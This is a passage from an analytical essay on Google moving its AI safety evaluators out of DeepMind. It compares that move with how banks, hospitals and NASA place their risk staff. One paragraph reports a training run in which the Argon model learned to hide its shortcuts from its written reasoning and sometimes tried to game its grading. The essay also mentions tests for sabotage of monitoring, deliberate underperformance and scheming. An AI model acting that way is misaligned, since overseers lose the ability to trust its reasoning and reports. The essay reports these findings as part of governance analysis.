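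The results were mixed but mostly reassuring. Gemini 3 Pro improved at answering questions about cloning DNA but not at troubleshooting virology experiments. In biology, chemistry and radiology, it mainly saved time by gathering public information. Its answers on nuclear subjects were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was already online. Google also looked at early results from an outside laboratory trial that compared novices who had help from chatbots, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet.

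Outside testers reached similar conclusions. Those who tested chemical and biological risks found that the model might save trained people time but gave less-trained users little help and sometimes hindered them. The radiological and nuclear testers rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels. Google doesn't name these testers in the chapter, although the British parliamentarians had asked for names three months earlier.

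Google ran its full set of tests on an earlier version of the model, then did limited testing on the final one. This is a practical way to meet a launch date, but it relies on someone correctly judging that the two versions are similar enough for the earlier results to apply.

A change in Google's method makes comparisons over time harder. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN risk. Google initially couldn't rule out that it had also reached the critical level, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Google then revised its framework, and under the new method Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the alert threshold. Google said the revision was better calibrated to real-world harm. That is plausible, since good answers to written questions don't necessarily lead to success in a laboratory. But the apparent improvement from one model to the next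 came at least partly from the change in method.

In July 2026, a month before news of the transfer, King told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that if a model reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She said no model had reached that level. Nobody had therefore seen by then whether a CBRN result could stop a launch at Google.

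### The first reports since the transfer

The Argon report has about a dozen pages on CBRN risk, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Going by its table of contents, Google assessed Argon against the tracked level as well as the critical one and added more fixed sets of questions. The check for deliberate underperformance is also new to the CBRN chapter. Outside testing of CBRN risk has about a page of its own. A later chapter covers how well Google's safeguards withstand attempts to get chemical or biological help from the model.

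The scope of the published testing therefore grew after the transfer, which counts against the fear that the evaluators would quickly become unable to do their work. The growth is weak evidence about the longer term, because much of the testing may have been done before the move. If the evaluators gradually have less contact with the developers, the effects are more likely to appear with models that Google began developing after the move.

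The most candid disclosure came in the safety post by Dragan and Popa, published two hours after the general release. They described a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, partly because the model had learned not to mention them. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. OpenAI's researchers had found much the same effect in a 2025 experiment, and Google's accident suggests that a company can cause it unintentionally.

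Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behavior, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A company that wanted only to reassure customers could have left out the accident and the gaming. But Dragan and Popa probably work with the groups that stayed in DeepMind, so their openness is better evidence about the laboratory's freedom to publish than about that of King's team in global affairs. A comparable test for her team would be publishing a study showing that Gemini harms some of its ordinary users.

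### The AI Safety Index

Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used public documents and the companies' survey answers, and the institute averaged their scores. Google DeepMind received a C, with 2.01 points on a scale where a C is worth 2.0. A year earlier, it received a C- with 1.76 points in the *AI Safety Index* (2025), and it received a C in the winter edition between the two.

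The latest edition can serve only as a baseline, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, almost three months before news of the transfer. The earlier rise of a quarter of a point is also hard to interpret, because the institute graded seven companies in the summer of 2025 and nine a year later, and it changed the indicators. Companies also choose how much to disclose. Only five of the eight companies in the winter edition answered the survey, according to Fortune (2025).

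Changes at other companies suggest that reorganizations have little effect on the grades. Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team out of the policy division in March 2026, and its grade was a C+ both before and after. Meta cut jobs in its risk organization in October 2025, and its grade then rose from a D in the winter edition to a D+ in the summer. The institute credited Meta with describing more of its risk analysis in its published safety framework. A company can evidently raise its grade by improving its documents, even with fewer people working on risk.

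The institute's written comments are more informative about the transfer than the grade is. The institute recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits. It also said it was unclear which internal body could "halt deployment independently of executive leadership". This problem already existed while King's team was in the laboratory, and Google has said nothing publicly about the move that solves it.

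The company-wide C also wouldn't help a buyer choose between two Gemini models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform, since they combine technical tests with governance and transparency.

### Test scores and organization charts

Test results for individual models are more specific, but a difference between two models is poor evidence about where a company should put its evaluators. King's team was in DeepMind when Google tested both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, yet Gemini 3 Pro solved far more of one set of hacking challenges. Even when evaluators stay in the same part of the company, results could differ widely because the company trained the two models on different data or with different rewards, or put more effort into safeguards for one of them.

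Comparing Google's models before and after August has the same problem. DeepMind got a new chief that month, the European Commission gained new powers to inspect and fine developers, and Google was preparing a new generation of Gemini. A researcher trying to isolate the effect of the transfer would need similar models that went through the same tests, some with evaluators inside the laboratory and some with evaluators outside it, and no company is likely to arrange that.

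Internal records would be more useful. Google could publish how many days its evaluators waited for each unreleased model, how much computing power they asked for and received, and how often managers rejected their advice. These figures would help readers check King's assurances, and Google could release most of them without helping attackers.

### Checks that depend less on Google's management

Outsiders can sometimes examine Google's reasoning without seeing the model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laboratory's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. They found the argument unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on test results and some of the ways it could fail. This gives critics specific reasoning to challenge,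 which a bare statement that a model passed its tests would not. But such reviewers still depend on Google to publish the argument and run the underlying tests properly.

Google is also piloting a way for outsiders to test its models without letting Google see the tests. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August 2026, around the time of the transfer. Google's partners are Singapore's AI safety institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons. The pilot addresses an old problem in outside testing. If testers share their questions, the company could train its next model on them and score better without making the model safer. But if the company shares the model's weights instead, it risks losing a very expensive secret.

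In the pilot, the model answers the evaluators' questions inside a sealed area of a computer in Google's cloud. The evaluators never see the model's weights, and Google never sees the questions. Each side can check cryptographically that its material will stay private. This setup protects the questions better than a contract can, because it doesn't rely on employees keeping a promise.

No manager at Google, in any division, could soften such a test by asking for easier questions. However, the pilot used Flash Lite, one of the smaller, cheaper Gemini models, and Google would still choose which models to submit. Isaac and colleagues didn't say that outsiders could demand a test before a launch, or that a bad result would delay the launch.

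The method suits tests with fixed questions, such as tests of whether a model knows something dangerous about a virus. It would be harder to use for red teaming, where experts improvise long lines of questioning, though a version of the system could perhaps allow it. It would help least with King's studies of people who grow attached to a chatbot, because that research needs real users and months of conversation.

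## Where banks, hospitals and NASA put their risk staff

Banks gave their risk officers very different standing before the 2008 financial crisis, and researchers could then see which banks lost the most. That is closer to a direct comparison than any AI company is likely to offer, since the company would have to test similar models with evaluators in two different parts of its organization. In health care, a US government office that investigates fraud has published its view of where compliance staff belong. After NASA lost its second space shuttle, investigators traced decades of trouble with the agency's safety offices.

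### Strong risk officers at American banks

A bank's risk officer has a job rather like an AI evaluator's. Traders and lenders earn bonuses on deals that look profitable now, and the risk officer is supposed to notice when the same deals could ruin the bank later. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks that took this job seriously ran fewer dangerous risks. They studied 72 large, publicly listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

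The researchers built an index from six facts about each bank in each year from 1994 to 2009. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average. The index measures the risk officer's rank and the board's attention to risk, but it provides little direct evidence about reporting lines because none of the six facts covers whom the officer reported to.

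The study measured danger by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly large difference, its tail risk the next year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. For a bank with average tail risk, that would be a useful but modest drop from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

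In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans and better share returns. A score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk about 11% lower and return on assets 89% higher, relative to the average for those years. The 89% figure is so large partly because bank profits were presumably low at the time. Ellul and Yerramilli urged great caution about both figures.

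Having a chief risk officer wasn't enough to keep a bank safe. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all did by 2008, when many were in deep trouble. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy supervisors, while traders and executives keep the real power. The safety teams that AI companies have promised the White House could likewise satisfy officials without having much power.

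### The problem of cautious banks

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also hire a strong risk officer, in which case the officer might deserve little credit for the lower risk. Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's results support this worry, because banks' attitudes to risk apparently persist even after a painful loss. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management in the following years, and they didn't strengthen it any more than other banks did.

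The researchers tried to address the problem in two main ways. They compared each bank with itself in different years, which removes any permanent difference in culture, and the link with tail risk remained. It also remained when they predicted each bank's index in later years from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A bank doesn't choose what its peers do, so differences predicted this way are less likely to reflect its own caution.

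Neither check settles the matter. A new chief executive might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year, which would make it look as if the promotion caused the sale. Ellul and Yerramilli thought both explanations were probably true and very hard to separate. Ellul returned to the problem in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), noting limited evidence that a bank's overall governance determines how strong its risk managers are.

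It is also unclear which part of the index mattered. During the crisis, fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were associated mainly with closer board oversight, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid risk officer. But when the researchers compared each bank with itself over the whole period, neither part on its own was significantly linked to tail risk.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

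The study closest to the dispute at Google is *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012). They collected data on 372 US banks but could find out who the chief risk officer reported to at only 85, most of them relatively large. They recorded each bank's arrangements in 2006 and followed its shares from July 2007 to December 2008.

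Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% of their value on average. The researchers compared banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board or to the chief executive with banks that had neither arrangement, adjusting for size, capital and other differences. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board kept about 24 percentage points more of their value, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive kept about 28 points less. These effects are very large and remained significant when the researchers changed the other factors in the calculation.

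But only seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. If one of those six banks had lost everything, the group's average would have fallen by about 12 points.

The result for the six is also hard to explain. If a senior reporting line protects a bank, the six should have done better than the other 72, which apparently had no chief risk officer or had one who reported to somebody else. Aebi and colleagues write that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, usually under the finance chief. Their explanation is that a chief executive bent on growth will neglect the risk officer's warnings. That could explain why the six did worse than the seven, but a finance chief seems just as likely to neglect those warnings.

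Aebi and colleagues acknowledged that they had no good way to rule out hidden differences between the banks. Sabato, one of the co-authors, worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so the study benefits from a practitioner's knowledge but may also reflect sympathy for giving risk officers more power.

Their other results suggest that creating a formal risk role or committee is not enough by itself. Putting the risk officer on the executive board made no significant difference. A dedicated risk committee was associated with worse returns, although more frequent meetings were associated with better ones. By their main estimate, a committee had to meet about seven times a year to offset the worse returns, but the average committee met about four times.

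Aebi and colleagues also warned that a powerful risk officer may cost a bank money in good years by stopping profitable bets. AI evaluators have the same difficulty, since a company can easily see what it loses by delaying a launch but may never know what the delay prevented.

### Why hospitals should keep compliance away from lawyers

American hospitals bill government insurance programs for much of their work, and a compliance officer is supposed to catch false or mistaken claims. In its 2023 guidance, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) advises that this officer should not lead or report to the legal or finance department, or give legal or financial advice, because other duties to the organization could make the officer less able to identify and raise risks.

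Suppose a compliance officer discovers that a hospital has charged for treatment it never gave. The finance chief would have to pay the money back. The hospital's lawyer has a duty to defend it, and might want as little as possible in writing until the size of the liability is clear. Even if both are honest, neither is well placed to decide how hard the officer should look for more cases. Kusserow (2023) warned of this conflict of interest in *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, and wrote that lawyers still oversee compliance at 15% of organizations.

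Arnold & Porter's *OIG publishes general compliance program guidance* (2023), a law firm's summary, called the advice a longstanding position. According to another firm, Hall Render, the inspector general had already largely required the separation in corporate integrity agreements, which health-care organizations typically sign when they settle fraud cases. The advice therefore draws on long experience with organizations that got into trouble, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of hospitals with different reporting lines would be. Outside corporate integrity agreements, the advice is voluntary.

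Lobbyists' duty to argue the company's case to the government is similar to a lawyer's duty, and Facebook's policy staff reportedly faced the same kind of conflict. The inspector general's reasoning therefore counts against Google's choice of division.

The health-care guidance also counts against leaving the evaluators where they were. HHS OIG recommends that compliance officers have no responsibility for delivering care or submitting bills and keep some distance from those operations. The equivalent at Google is DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini. Under that guidance, Google would have moved King out of DeepMind but had her report to Sundar Pichai or Alphabet's board.

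HHS OIG also recommends that the compliance officer be able to read any relevant record and interview anyone connected with the organization. The board should regularly check that the officer has enough staff and money, and should meet the officer at least quarterly, with part of each meeting held in private. If the private session is routine, managers have no reason to wonder why the board has suddenly asked to see the officer alone.

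Unlike Aebi and colleagues, the inspector general accepts the risk officer reporting to the chief executive, provided the officer can also go directly to the board. Six banks are too few to show that this arrangement is a mistake, especially because it isn't clear whether their risk officers had direct access to the board.

### NASA's safety offices

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

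Part of the trouble was that NASA's safety offices depended on funding tied to the programs they were supposed to oversee. Congress had made NASA set up these separate offices after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety chief who would report to the head of NASA and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the post within months but withheld the direct authority, and safety staff around the country still relied on other programs for funds. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA still hadn't centralized the funding when the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003.

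NASA's managers told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without the analysis to justify them and had stayed silent in meetings where they were supposed to act as a check. Funding can't explain all of this, because the shuttle program was also under heavy schedule pressure. Warwick's FlightGlobal report on the findings noted that the program's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

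While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers tried to work out how much damage the foam had done. According to the board, they had a good leader and the right expertise, but their mandate was vague and they had little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board called this lack of connection the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the foam. It is the most worrying part of the Columbia case for King's team, because these engineers needed someone in power to listen to them rather than more distance from the program.

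The board recommended an independent technical authority, with separate funding, to control the shuttle's technical requirements and any waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said. The board also called for an independent safety organization with authority over safety staff at every level, according to the report's summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

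Google's closest equivalent to a waiver is the judgment that a model that met the alert threshold has not reached a critical level, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro's hacking tests. By the board's reasoning, someone outside DeepMind would make that judgment. The transfer would make this easier to arrange, but Google hasn't said that it gave King's team that power.

In 2002, a task force had gone further and proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for a launch. NASA and its main contractor would have held the other two. The Columbia board thought the plan imperfect but agreed that an independent office should be able to halt preparations for a flight.

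Accident investigators know the outcome, which can make any weakness look like a cause. NASA flew dozens of successful missions between the Challenger and Columbia accidents with much the same safety offices. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also observed that an organization's culture can persist through reorganizations, as NASA's did after Challenger.

### The design these fields share

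Experts in all three fields recommend some version of the same design, in which the people who check for danger are separate from those under pressure to deliver, have guaranteed access to what they need to see, and can go directly to the board or, in a government agency, to its head.

| | Banks | Health care | NASA | Google after the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from people under pressure to deliver | Independent risk officers, to restrain traders and executives | No role in care, billing, law or finance | Technical authority with separate funding | Outside DeepMind, but in the division that lobbies |
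| Guaranteed access | Not measured in the two studies | Any relevant record or person | Control of requirements and waivers | Assurances from King, reported by the press |
| Direct route to the top | Smaller losses at seven banks | Board meetings at least quarterly, partly in private | Safety chief reporting to the head of the agency, proposed in 1986 | None announced |

Separation is the strongest feature of Google's arrangement, since King's team has left the laboratory that has to release Gemini. But NASA's experience raises the question of who controls the team's resources. If DeepMind's managers decide how much of the laboratory's computing power the evaluators get, the team will still depend on the organization it checks for one of its most important needs. An allocation from Pichai's office would avoid that, wherever the team is placed in the company.

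The evaluators' access is harder to judge from outside, because the public has only King's assurances about it. Google could adopt a rule like the health-care one without moving any staff. The rule would let the evaluators request any version of a model and question any engineer without first justifying the request to a manager.

Nothing Google has published suggests that King meets Alphabet's directors without other executives present, or that she did before the transfer, so the move probably didn't take away a route to the board. The anonymous reports that directors receive under California's law are a poor substitute for a conversation. Private meetings would be the easiest of the three elements to add, since holding one every quarter requires no change to the organization chart.

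### Where AI differs

Banks are much easier to study than AI companies because people agree on how to measure their failures. A loan that is 90 days overdue counts as a bad loan at any of the banks Ellul and Yerramilli studied, and share prices are public every day. AI companies have no equivalent measure of how dangerous a model is. Google changed how it assessed CBRN risk between one model and the next. Without a common measure, directors would struggle to tell whether an evaluator was too cautious, and researchers can't yet compare AI companies the way they have compared banks.

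AI also has few well-documented accidents. Investigators could examine Columbia's wreckage, and the bank researchers could study 72 companies and two financial crises. When a chatbot helps someone with a dangerous experiment, there may be no trace of it, and nobody records an accident when a user slowly withdraws from friends. Only a handful of companies lead in AI, and they reorganize so often that a reporting line may not last long enough for anyone to judge its effects.

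Regulators give risk staff in the older industries more support than AI evaluators get. Bank holding companies file detailed financial reports with the Federal Reserve, and the health department's inspector general can require an independent compliance officer as part of a settlement. A risk officer who is losing an argument can therefore warn that the regulator will object. AI evaluators can increasingly give the same warning, but the rules are new and mostly let companies choose their own reporting lines.

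Moving risk staff away from the teams they check probably does more harm in AI than in banking, because AI testers depend more on the people who build the model. A bank's risk officer can learn a good deal from records of loans and trades.

An AI company's directors may also have less reason than a bank's to listen to risk staff. When a bank ignores its risk officer, its shareholders can lose money, and the bank studies mainly measured that kind of loss. An AI product may harm people outside the company even while it makes money. If King's team brought Alphabet's directors a study of harm to devoted Gemini users, the directors might find it easy to delay acting. Publishing the study could do more for those users than a private meeting with the board.
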